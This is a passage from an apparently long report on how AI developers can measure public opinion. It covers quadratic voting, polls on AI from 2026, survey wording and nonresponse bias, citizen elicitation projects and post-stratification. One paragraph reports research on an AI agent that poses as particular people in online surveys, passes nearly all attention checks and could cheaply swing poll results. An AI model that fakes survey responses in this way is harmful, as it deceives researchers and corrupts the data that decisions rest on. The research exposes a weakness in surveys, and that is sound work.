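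u × v − v²

which is greatest when v = u/2. Someone who cares twice as much therefore buys twice as many votes, and counting the votes adds up the intensities. If every vote cost one credit, she would do best to put all her credits on the issue she cared about most. (The calculation assumes that credits are equally valuable to everyone, and that people think each vote is equally likely to matter.)

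The budget limits how far a small minority can get. With 100 credits, nobody can buy more than ten votes on an issue. If 90 people in a hundred each buy one vote, the other ten can narrowly outvote them by spending all their credits, 100 votes to 90. One person spending everything would lose to 99 opponents who each bought one vote, but would win if no more than nine of them did.

In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) tested whether quadratic budgets measure intensity better than ordinary survey questions. In October 2018 they asked 3,551 Americans about ten policies, including gun control and a higher minimum wage, and randomly assigned each person to one of three methods. The first group rated how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy. The second did the same and also rated how important each issue was to them personally. The third had 100 credits to spend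 on votes for or against the policies.

The researchers then looked at which answers best predicted what people did. Everyone had entered a lottery with $100 prizes and could promise part of any winnings to a group campaigning on either side of gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them did more tasks, such as writing to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

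The ordinary ratings worked reasonably well, but too many people chose the same answer. For example, nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for men and women, which hid the differences among respondents. When people had to spend credits, those who bought more votes for equal pay were more likely to be women, who had more to gain from it.

Quadratic votes predicted donations significantly better than ratings did. In the later tasks, votes were at least twice as strongly related to donations as ratings were, though the smaller sample made those results less certain. Adding the importance question to the ratings strengthened their relationship to donations in those tasks by at most 50%, and the improvement was never statistically clear. But the later tasks couldn't establish that the quadratic method was better than ratings plus importance.

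The method also had some drawbacks. People had to watch a 90-second video explaining it, and 6% dropped out, compared with 1% for the other methods. The answers contained more noise as well as more information. It is also unclear how much the quadratic rule helped, since any method that forces people to choose between issues might do as well.

### Can anyone compare two people's feelings?

Predicting who will donate is easier than showing that one person's three votes express as much concern as another's. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It also affects ratings, because people mean different things by "extremely important".

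A fixed budget mainly shows how one person's concerns compare with each other. Someone who cares slightly about one issue and not about the rest can spend all 100 credits on it and get ten votes, while someone with ten serious worries who divides her credits equally can buy only three votes on each. Measuring intensity in money or hours doesn't solve the problem, because giving up $50 or an afternoon is much harder for some people than for others.

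But a developer doesn't always need a precise comparison. It can be confident that losing a job is worse than waiting an extra second for an answer. If its best guess is that a 10% minority cares 200 times as much as everyone else, that guess could be 20 times too high and the true ratio would still be above the break-even point of 9. If its best guess is 12, it shouldn't rely on the result. Just counting the people on each side doesn't avoid comparing their feelings, because it gives the same answer as assuming that everyone cares equally.

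A developer who rewards strong feelings may also encourage people to exaggerate theirs. A quadratic budget helps, since pretending to care about one issue leaves fewer credits for the others, but it doesn't restrain someone who cares about only one issue. Action that takes time or money is harder to fake, but Goidel, Davis and Gaddie ask what anyone should conclude about people who can't spare either.

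People may also feel strongly for reasons that make it doubtful whether they should get what they want. They may depend on a product in a way they regret, or believe something false about what will replace it. Kendall and Carey describe a man who, on payday, wants most of all to disappear and start again, but goes home to his family out of duty. Anyone who measured only the strength of his desires would misjudge what he thinks he should do.

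An AI company isn't a neutral judge of which complaints are irrational, because dismissing them saves it money. It could test its judgment by correcting a false belief and seeing whether people still object, or by asking heavy users how much they would like to be using the product in a year. It should be just as suspicious of apparent indifference. Job applicants who don't know that an AI tool rejected them can't be angry about it, and some might care a great deal if they found out.

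### Complaints that don't belong in the sum

Suppose a chatbot will reveal private addresses, which makes it slightly better at finding people, and it gives a woman's address to a violent former partner. If ten million users each get ten cents' worth of convenience from the feature, the total benefit is $1 million. Most people would think it wrong even to ask whether her fear is worth more than that.

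Many theories of democracy allow a few who care a lot to outweigh many who care a little. Levitsky and Ziblatt, in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, argue that democracies must protect some rights from majorities. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, want votes to reflect how much each person has at stake, but they would not sacrifice some people's vital interests to benefit others, except in extreme cases.

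Unlike an intense preference, a right doesn't depend on how upset anyone is. The woman has a claim against the company even if she never learns how her former partner found her. One report that the company can confirm is enough, and a thousand more signatures would add only pressure to investigate. Likewise, anger alone doesn't give a million users a right to a particular model.

People often describe ordinary preferences as rights. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the complaint would still be valid if the person making it hardly minded. A complaint about a leaked address would be, but a complaint that a chatbot has become less chatty would not. Wanting fair notice before losing a tool one has paid for is somewhere in between. Serious harm needs similar treatment. If a few users say that a product is making them suicidal, the developer should find out whether it is, regardless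 of how many other users enjoy it.

### Should the people most affected have more say?

According to the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray trace the idea to Roman law in *The All-Affected Principle* (2024). Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion, but noticed how far it went. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that people in Latin America should be able to vote in U.S. elections.

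The philosopher Robert Goodin accepted this kind of conclusion in 2007, arguing that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them. The word "might" matters because who is affected depends on what gets decided, which nobody knows beforehand. His later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, argues that it once made sense for neighbours to govern themselves together because they had the most effect on each other's lives, but that distant people now affect each other too. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, accepts that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but argues that the principle then can't settle who belongs in which electorate, which was its original purpose.

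Fung and Gray point out that many writers apply the principle to companies, and that there are weaker forms of influence than a vote, such as a duty to review how a decision will affect people. An AI company can't hold a worldwide vote every time it updates a model, but it could review how its decisions will affect illustrators and job applicants as well as subscribers.

The principle covers who should have influence, but not how much. Angell and Huseby think each person's vote should be weighted in proportion to how much the decision affects her. Their main example has three people and three decisions. If we add some numbers, each of three proposed features might be worth 10 to a different user and −1 to each of the other two. With equal votes, every feature loses by two to one and nobody gains anything. With weighted votes, every feature wins by 10 to 2, and each user ends up with 10 −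 1 − 1 = 8. So people can gain from a system that sometimes overrules them, as long as they take turns being the minority that cares a lot. If the same user wanted all three features, she would gain 30 and the others would lose 3 each.

Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would prevent this by giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them, much as quadratic budgets do. Angell and Huseby disagree, arguing that a person's say in one decision shouldn't depend on her say in others. A blind user, for example, might have a lot at stake in every change to an app's design, and an equal budget would leave her few votes for each one. Angell and Huseby's own proposal could favour the rich, who have property at stake in many decisions. They reply that having more money at stake doesn't necessarily mean having stronger interests, and that control over one's life matters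 more to people who have little of it.

Weighting people by how much they have at stake can give very different results from weighting them by how loudly they protest. A rejected job applicant may have a lot at stake and say nothing, while someone else may march for hours about a product that will never affect her.

### The case for counting heads

Majoritarians distrust all these weights. Dahl himself saw majority rule as inclusive, since everyone has an equal vote. Democracy Paradox's *Robert A. Dahl* (2019), a review of the 1956 book, adds that the minorities a political system protects are too often the rich and powerful. The political theorist Henry Mayo, whom Kendall and Carey quote, admitted that it would be absurd for a lukewarm 51% to overrule a passionate 49%. But he thought this would hardly ever happen, except perhaps to permanent or alienated minorities.

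A count is also harder to manipulate than a total weighted by intensity. Suppose 1% of users want a feature and everyone else objects. Under weighting, a company that estimates that the 1% care 80 times as much as the others can remove the feature, and one that estimates 120 times has to keep it. The company would be tempted to choose whichever estimate saves it money. Nobody outside could tell which estimate was right, whereas anyone with access to the votes can check a count.

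The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, whom Angell and Huseby cite, reply that the usual argument for equal votes assumes people have roughly equal stakes. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people who are barely affected overrule those who are badly affected. Their argument seems right for many product decisions, such as whether to remove a feature that blind users rely on and others hardly notice.

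The argument for giving more weight to people who care a lot is much less persuasive for a decision such as whether to build superintelligence. If the technology could kill everyone or transform everyone's life, a person who marches against it has no more at stake than a neighbour who has never thought about it. The marcher's stronger feelings may come from knowing more, worrying more or having a friend who organises protests. Those are reasons to listen to her arguments, but not to give her wishes more weight than her neighbour's.

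## Do surveys tell AI developers more?

Protests, boycotts and open letters don't show AI developers what people who took no part in them want. If participants' wishes shouldn't outweigh everyone else's, developers need to know what the others want too, and someone has to ask them.

A probability sample can be used to estimate what a whole population thinks. Pollsters pick people at random, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. On 24–28 September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel it had built this way. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace.

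The poll's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. For a simple random sample of n people the margin is at most about 0.98 / √n, so the effective sample size was

n_eff = (0.98 / 0.029)² ≈ 1,140

That is lower than 2,140 mainly because pollsters count some people's answers more than others' to make the sample match the population.

A poll's margin of error covers only chance differences in who gets picked. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 American elections and found that typical errors were about twice what the stated margins implied. If AP-NORC's poll was off by the same factor, its effective sample size was about 285. That is still far larger than for the comments at the Boston housing meetings, whose effective sample size was about two. But there is no election or official record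 against which to check polls about AI.

Pollsters can also repeat a question word for word, which makes it easier to follow a trend. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021. The figure reached 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since. It was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. London's AI marches grew many times larger after the summer of 2025. Pew's figures are for a different country, so they don't prove that the marches grew without any rise in concern, but they show why a developer should check surveys before assuming that larger marches mean more people are concerned.

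Average concern held steady between 2024 and 2026, but it rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

### What did Americans tell pollsters in 2026?

Several pollsters asked about AI in September 2026, when researchers' warnings were in the news. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of over 2,000 adults saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The headline goes further than those answers, since people can think a disaster is possible without being terrified of it. In the same poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development.

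Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, so the 68% doesn't show how many people wanted both.

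In October, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette released a poll that was only about superintelligence, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Of the 1,000 registered voters polled, 58% opposed companies building it, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave American adults four options for what AI companies should do. Of those surveyed, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

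| Poll, September 2026 | Who answered | Position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 64% |
| Politico | over 2,000 adults | AI is advanced enough to justify a pause | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | adults | Stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | adults | Slow down | 47% |
| Data for Progress | over 1,300 likely voters | Support the Sanders–Casar bill | 68% |
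| Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered voters | Oppose building superintelligence | 58% |

These results are compatible. Many people who want AI to slow down will probably back a pause if the only alternative is to carry on, but fewer will choose to stop when slowing down is also an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

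Polls about extinction also need careful reading. Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed a few months earlier by the magazine The Argument thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might well be concerned, call the chance moderate and still say that extinction is unlikely.

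### How far does the wording move the answer?

The clearest evidence comes from a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank focused on AI's risks. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation, by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, the ban lost by 66% to 21%. So at least 63 − 21 = 42% of voters chose a ban only when nobody offered them standards. A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% chose a ban, and a lobbyist that only 21% did. (Support for banning a local data centre also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative came with safeguards.)

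Pollsters can also influence answers by saying who supports an idea. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67% of respondents favoured a pause and 16% opposed it when told that "some experts" had proposed it. The pause would last only until stronger regulations were in place, which probably also made it more attractive.

The answers a survey offers also affect its results. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) asked people to choose whether AI was "a big threat", "concerning", "intriguing" or "exciting", and counted the 71% who chose either of the first two as negative. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% do. The institute offered no such middle option, so someone comparing its 71% with Pew's 52% might wrongly conclude that the public had turned sharply against AI.

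Campaign groups' polls don't always get the most dramatic results. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. According to Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* (2025), Gallup found that 80% wanted the government to prioritise safety even if it meant slower development. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that had campaigned for AI regulation, reported in *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) that only 57% in its own poll wanted more government oversight of AI companies if it meant slower progress. One possible reason is that fewer people like "government oversight" than "safety".

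A survey's sponsor still decides what to ask. A survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition makes it easier to agree. To measure a sponsor's influence properly, researchers would have to give the sponsor's wording and a neutral one to random halves of the same sample.

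### Do people mean what they tell pollsters?

Some people who answer a survey question had no opinion until the pollster asked. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse looked at Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Answers to one question, about the government's role in housing and electric power, were just as consistent over four years as over two, so people didn't seem to be changing their minds gradually. Converse concluded that many of them had "non-attitudes" and were answering more or less at random.

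Suppose that a share k of people have a fixed opinion and everyone else tosses a coin. Then

k + (1 − k) / 2 = 13/20

which gives k = 30%. The political scientist Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions can make people with real opinions look inconsistent, so the true share may be much higher.

People have had little time to form opinions about superintelligence, so non-attitudes (answers given without a real opinion) are a serious worry. But random answers pull results towards 50%, and many AI results are far from 50%. Among people who took a side on the Sanders–Casar bill, 73% supported it. If a share k of them had a real opinion and were all in favour, while the rest split evenly, then k + (1 − k) / 2 = 0.73 and k is 46%. If some of those with a real opinion were opposed, k would have to be higher. A developer therefore can't dismiss a lopsided result by pointing out that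 many respondents were guessing, unless the guessers tended to guess the same way.

Surveys only sometimes tell developers more, because people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe an experiment in which about 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, while about 57% of a similar group agreed with the reverse.

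Agreement bias may have inflated some AI survey results. The AI Policy Institute's three agree-or-disagree statements, such as one calling for a guaranteed off switch, got 82% to 86% support. Its eight other questions about federal oversight, most of which gave people a choice between two positions, got 59% to 78%. The proposals differed, so the format may explain only part of the gap. Mixed feelings can also look like agreement bias, because someone could sensibly expect both harm and benefit from AI. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% expected AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% expected valuable ones.

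A survey can test how firm an opinion is by presenting arguments against it. In a University of Maryland survey (2025), majorities of Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but still favoured five proposals for regulating AI.

People can also say they want something in a survey without giving anything up for it. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy et al., 2005) compared what people said they would pay for things with what they paid when the money was real. In the median comparison, the hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one, and in some studies the gap was much bigger.

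Pollsters often try to include a tradeoff in AI questions with a phrase such as "even if it slows down AI development". But for the 64% of Americans who already think AI is developing too quickly, slower development is a benefit. The question would be harder if it included a loss they might care about, such as a medical treatment arriving five years later. Quadratic budgets and donations, as in the experiment by Cavaillé and colleagues, come closer to making respondents give something up.

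### Who answers, and are they all people?

Most people pollsters contact don't take part. In *Assessing the Representativeness of Public Opinion Surveys* (2012), Pew reported that the response rate of its telephone polls had fallen from 36% in 1997 to 9%. In one of those polls, 55% said they had volunteered for an organisation in the past year, compared with 27% in a government survey with a much higher response rate. The figures for contacting a public official were 31% and 10%. Polls, like protests, therefore over-represent civically active people.

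The effect on opinion estimates is often small. If people who contact officials were 20 points more worried about AI than everyone else, a sample with 21 points too many of them would overstate worry by 0.21 × 20, or about 4 points. Pew found that its polls still matched the public well on many other measures, including party. A low response rate is a much bigger problem when people decide whether to answer based on the topic. If a pollster invites people to "a survey about the dangers of AI", those who worry about AI may be more likely to reply.

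AI agents can now fake responses to surveys that recruit volunteers online. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one that answers while pretending to be a particular person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), he reported that it passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. He calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election.

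Those polls were very close. Reversing most results about AI would take far more fake responses. If 580 of 1,000 voters oppose building superintelligence, it would take 160 fake supporters to bring opposition down to half. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 78% preferred safety standards to no regulation and 8% preferred no regulation, so a tie would take about 700 fakes. But when a company uses an online survey to choose between two versions of a product, the result may well be close enough for a few dozen fakes to decide it.

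The institute recruited through online panels and weighted people differently if they passed its attention checks, but those checks wouldn't have caught Westwood's agent. Probability panels such as AP-NORC's and Pew's are safer because people can't sign themselves up, though a real panel member could still let an AI agent fill in the questionnaire.

### If AI worries people, why does it rank so low?

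In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction was likely and did not name AI, so only about 2% thought it was likely and named AI. The other 4% who named AI presumably had different reasons, such as jobs.

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* reports answers to a question that lets Americans name any problem facing the country. It has no separate category for AI, and only 1% of answers are about advances in computers and technology. People who fear losing work to AI may say "unemployment", so other categories probably include some concern about AI. Gizmodo reported another survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other over the past year.

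People who rank AI low may still care about it. Someone who can't pay the rent may put housing and prices first and still want AI companies to slow down. But Jain argues that AI's dangers remain theoretical for people who haven't seen them in their own lives, and surveys about work support this. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults about their own jobs, 28%, or about 40% of those with a job, were very or somewhat worried that they might lose work or hours because of AI.

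The polls therefore suggest worry about AI is broad but mostly not intense, much like the opposition in world A. That would help explain the small marches, and it means opinion could change quickly once people have more at stake.

### Should everyone's answer count the same?

The sociologist Herbert Blumer thought that polls measured the wrong thing, even when pollsters did their work well. In *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling* (1948), he argued that people influence decisions mostly through groups, such as unions, companies and churches, and that some groups have far more influence than others. Politicians consider who holds an opinion and what those people can do about it. Pollsters ignore these groups and count each person equally, so their results describe a collection of individuals who never act together as a single body.

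SAG-AFTRA, for example, represents only about one American adult in 1,650. A random poll of 1,000 adults would probably include none of its members, and one member would make up only 0.1% of the sample. A company that relied on such a poll wouldn't have foreseen the union's video game strike.

Verba, who co-wrote *Voice and Equality* and knew how far activists differ from everyone else, defended polls in *The Citizen as Respondent* (1996). He argued that surveys are valuable for democracy because they count people equally. A survey reaches even people without money, skills or connections, because the pollster seeks them out.

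Blumer and Verba can both be right, because Blumer was describing how influence works and Verba was defending what citizens deserve. Blumer's account is more useful to a developer trying to predict who will cause trouble, but a developer that wants to know what the people it affects want should start with Verba's case for counting them equally. Equal counting still doesn't address Blumer's objection that respondents don't choose the questions. Before August 2025, a pollster might easily not have thought to ask ChatGPT users how much notice they wanted before losing a model, but the users who protested raised the issue themselves.

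### What happened when developers asked people directly?

Some AI companies have tried elicitation, asking a chosen set of people for their preferences by survey, interview or deliberation. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements, and because they wrote the statements themselves, they had much more control over the agenda than ordinary survey respondents do. The project, Collective Constitutional AI, turned the most widely accepted statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model.

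About half of the content of the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each version. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics.

That model was only an experiment, but Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of Claude 3, released in 2024. The method helped less with disagreements because it kept only statements popular across different groups of voters. For example, participants were divided over whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, so the project's constitution left that question out. A developer still has to decide what its model will do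 in such cases.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult requests, and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and held back others, including proposals on erotica and on political content tailored to individuals. This process connected public opinion to the product more directly than a march does, though OpenAI chose both the requests and which disagreements to act on.

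Anthropic's *What 81,000 People Want from AI* (2026) reports interviews from December 2025, in which an AI interviewer built on Claude asked 80,508 Claude users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, about their hopes and fears. Their most common worries were AI's unreliability (27%) and its effect on jobs and the economy (22%). About two-thirds were positive about AI overall, whereas 9% of Americans told Pew they were more excited than concerned.

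Some of that gap comes from the questions and from the other 158 countries. But everyone in the study already used Claude and had chosen to spend time talking to it, so people who avoid AI were missing. As with the Facebook vaccination survey, a bigger sample wouldn't fix this. The study is better evidence of what users want to do with AI and why, since an interviewer can ask follow-up questions. It described people's hopes and fears but didn't announce any changes to Claude, so outsiders can't easily tell what Anthropic did differently because of it.

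### Do people want something else after they've talked it over?

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen people, gives them time to question experts, and asks them for recommendations. This partly answers Converse, because members have to think about a subject before giving an opinion. In Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI in November 2023, in which 11 randomly selected people attended events around the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Their recommendations included a global body to govern AI and help for workers whose jobs change. In 2024 Belgium held a larger panel of 60 people, who met over three weekends to discuss AI in Europe.

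Both panels, one of 11 people and the other of 60, were too small to measure how widely the public holds a view. If they were treated as polls, their margins of error would be about 30 and 13 percentage points. Usually only a small share of the people invited to an assembly accept, though organisers can balance the group by age, sex, education and opinion. Neither panel had any authority over an AI company, and neither is known to have led to a product change.

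An assembly can provide an informed opinion with reasons. Its members might begin by supporting a pause, as many poll respondents do, and end by preferring a regulator with the power to stop particular systems. If the organisers chose the experts fairly, that shift would suggest what more people might want if they heard the same evidence. It wouldn't show that the public had changed its mind, since the rest of the public hadn't heard the evidence. A company that runs its own assembly will be tempted to choose experts who agree with it, so it should let someone else choose them.

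## How can a developer combine the two kinds of evidence?

A company can't convene a citizens' assembly every time it changes a product. More often it has already made the change, people are angry, and it has to interpret a petition, some comments and a rise in cancellations.

Imagine a company with 2 million subscribers to its chatbot. It withdraws a memory feature, which let the chatbot use details from earlier conversations, because the feature was expensive to run and sometimes brought up private matters while other people could see the screen. Two weeks later, a petition to restore it has 40,000 signatures and more people than usual are cancelling. (All the figures for this company are invented.)

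### Who acted, and out of how many?

The company should list the people the withdrawal affects before it looks at who complained. Its logs show that 500,000 subscribers used the memory feature in the month before it was withdrawn. The other 1.5 million subscribers helped pay for it, and some people who never subscribed had their details stored because a friend mentioned them. The company decides it most needs to hear from the 500,000 who used the feature.

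Surveying only customers isn't enough when a decision also affects other people. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about it displacing jobs, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all.

Each action needs its own denominator, which is the number of people who could have taken it. All 500,000 users could have signed the petition, but only 400,000 could have cancelled, because the other 100,000 get the chatbot through an employer.

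Cancelling also took more effort than signing. Signing took a minute, while the company thinks a typical user would need five hours to move their notes and half-finished work to a rival. Someone who relies on the feature because of a brain injury might need much longer, so the cancellations probably under-represent the people who miss it most.

Next, the company screens the petition for duplicates and fakes. It removes 6,000 repeated email addresses and checks a random 200 of the remaining 34,000 signatures. It finds that 106 belong to people who used the feature, which implies about 18,000 in all, give or take 2,400. From the cancellations, it subtracts the 2,500 memory users who would have left in an ordinary fortnight. It also looks for opposing views and finds 900 memory users who wrote to say they were glad the feature had gone.

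| Action | Raw count | After checking | Who could have acted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | 40,000 | about 18,000 | 500,000 | 3.6% |
| Cancelling | 4,120 | 1,620 more than usual | 400,000 | 0.41% |
| Writing in support of the withdrawal | 1,100 | 900 | 500,000 | 0.18% |

Twenty memory users signed in objection for every one who wrote in support. But the supporters already have what they want, so few of them have any reason to write. If supporters were a twentieth as likely to write as objectors were to sign, the two sides would be the same size.

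A company can do some of this arithmetic with real protests. Gizmochina (2026) reported that over 22,000 people had signed a petition to save GPT-4o, which OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose each day. If that 0.1% was 450,000 to 900,000 people, and every signer was a daily GPT-4o user, between 2% and 5% of those users had signed.

A company can also count the same evidence twice when it combines sources. #Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026), the protesters' own case for bringing GPT-4o back, cites 61,846 posts, 645 survey respondents and more than 1,300 testimonies. Wu also analysed 61,846 posts, presumably the same ones, so a developer who reads both documents should count them once.

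### What should the survey ask?

The company should read people's reasons before it writes a survey, because those reasons suggest which answers to offer. Suppose it reads 500 randomly chosen comments from the petition and finds that many people are tired of explaining their job to the chatbot every morning. Others lost months of saved notes overnight. They might be satisfied with a way to download their notes, which would be much cheaper than restoring the feature.

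Comments are much less useful for estimating how common each reason is. Only 40% of the #keep4o posts clear enough for Wu to classify gave a reason, and 2% were mainly about alternatives or ways of switching. A developer could have concluded that hardly anyone wanted help with switching, when most people hadn't written about it. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026), a case study of sorting comments automatically, warns against treating the tone of comments as a measure of satisfaction with a product.

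The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 AI products that ask for feedback and found that the forms were often hard to find or confusingly worded. A company that moved its form to a more obvious place could get twice as many complaints even if its users were just as happy as before.

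For the survey, the company should choose people at random from everyone who used the feature in the month before the withdrawal. A list of current subscribers would leave out those who had cancelled. The invitation shouldn't mention the feature, or people who care about it will be more likely to reply.

The survey then needs to measure what people want and how strongly they want it. It could ask whether they want the feature back, prefer it gone or don't mind, and whether a download would be enough. To measure how strongly they feel, it could ask each person to choose between their preferred outcome and a monthly discount of $1, $5 or $20, with the amount assigned at random.

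### Is it 60% or 10%?

The threshold model predicts a 0.41% cancellation rate for a five-hour action in both world A and world B. In world A, 60% object and would give up an hour on average, while in world B, 10% object and would give up an average of 1.56 hours. The cancellation rate therefore can't distinguish between the two worlds, and neither can the petition, which shows only that at least 3.6% object.

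A random sample of 400 people can distinguish world A, where 60% object, from world B, where 10% do. About 240 of them should object in world A, give or take 19, and about 40 in world B, give or take 12. Even with a sample of 20, a company that concluded it was in world A whenever seven or more people objected would be right more than 99% of the time in either world. The larger sample is useful because the true share may be neither 60% nor 10%, and 400 people give an estimate with a margin of error of about 5 points.

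Not everyone will reply, of course. But for 10% opposition to look like 60%, objectors would have to be 13.5 times as likely to answer as everyone else:

(60 / 40) ÷ (10 / 90) = 13.5

That is far more than the 5.5 estimated for comments at the Boston-area housing meetings, and those people had chosen to come and talk about housing.

A second action can help the company tell world A from world B. Suppose the company also invites memory users to fill in a detailed form that takes an hour. The model predicts 110,000 forms in world A and 26,000 in world B. However, if only a quarter of users in world A heard about the form, about 28,000 would fill it in, and the company could easily mistake world A for world B.

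The developer can avoid this problem by personally inviting 1,000 randomly chosen users to complete the form. About 220 should do so in world A and 53 in world B. Completing the form takes effort, as protesting does, and the developer knows how many people it invited, as in a survey, so this method has some of the advantages of both. But a few people will complete the form because they enjoy filling in forms, and others will be too busy, however strongly they object.

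Once the survey has established breadth, the cancellations become more useful, because the company can solve the model for mean intensity. Suppose the survey's estimate is 60%. Then

m = c / ln(b / turnout) = 5 / ln(0.60 / 0.00405) ≈ 1 hour

The answer hardly changes if the true breadth is 55% or 65%. It depends much more on the guess about how long cancelling takes, since m would be only 0.6 hours if cancelling took three hours instead of five. If people's survey choices suggest they value the feature far more than this, they may be exaggerating, or they may have stayed because no rival has anything similar.

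In world A, 300,000 users would give up a total of 300,000 hours to get the feature back. In world B, 50,000 users would give up a total of 78,000 hours. The company would see the same number of cancellations in both worlds, but restoring the feature would be worth nearly four times as much to its users in world A.

### How did Xbox players predict an election?

The people who answer a survey may still differ from those who don't. Suppose 264 of the 400 respondents, or 66%, want the memory feature back. The logs show that 300 of the 400 had used it daily, but only half of all memory users did. Among the daily users who replied, 72% want it back, compared with 48% of the occasional users. Giving each group its true share of the population makes the estimate

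0.5 × 72% + 0.5 × 48% = 60%

This is post-stratification. In general, if group j has N_j people in the population and an estimated share y_j of them hold a view, the estimate for everyone is

Σ(N_j × y_j) / ΣN_j

When respondents are divided by many traits, some groups have few people or none. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues faced this problem in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, which used a poll open to anyone on the Xbox gaming platform. During the 45 days before the 2012 American presidential election, 345,858 people answered. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost.

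Wang and colleagues divided respondents by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. That made 176,256 possible groups, with an average of about two respondents in each. Because the groups were so small, they used multilevel regression, a model that estimates how each trait changes the chance of supporting Barack Obama, and relies less on traits for which there is little data. The estimate for a group with no respondents, such as older Republican women with degrees in a small state, draws on other older people, other Republicans and other women. They then weighted the groups using 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters. On the day before the election, their estimate of Obama's share was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. Even for women over 65, the estimate was one point away from the 2012 exit poll.

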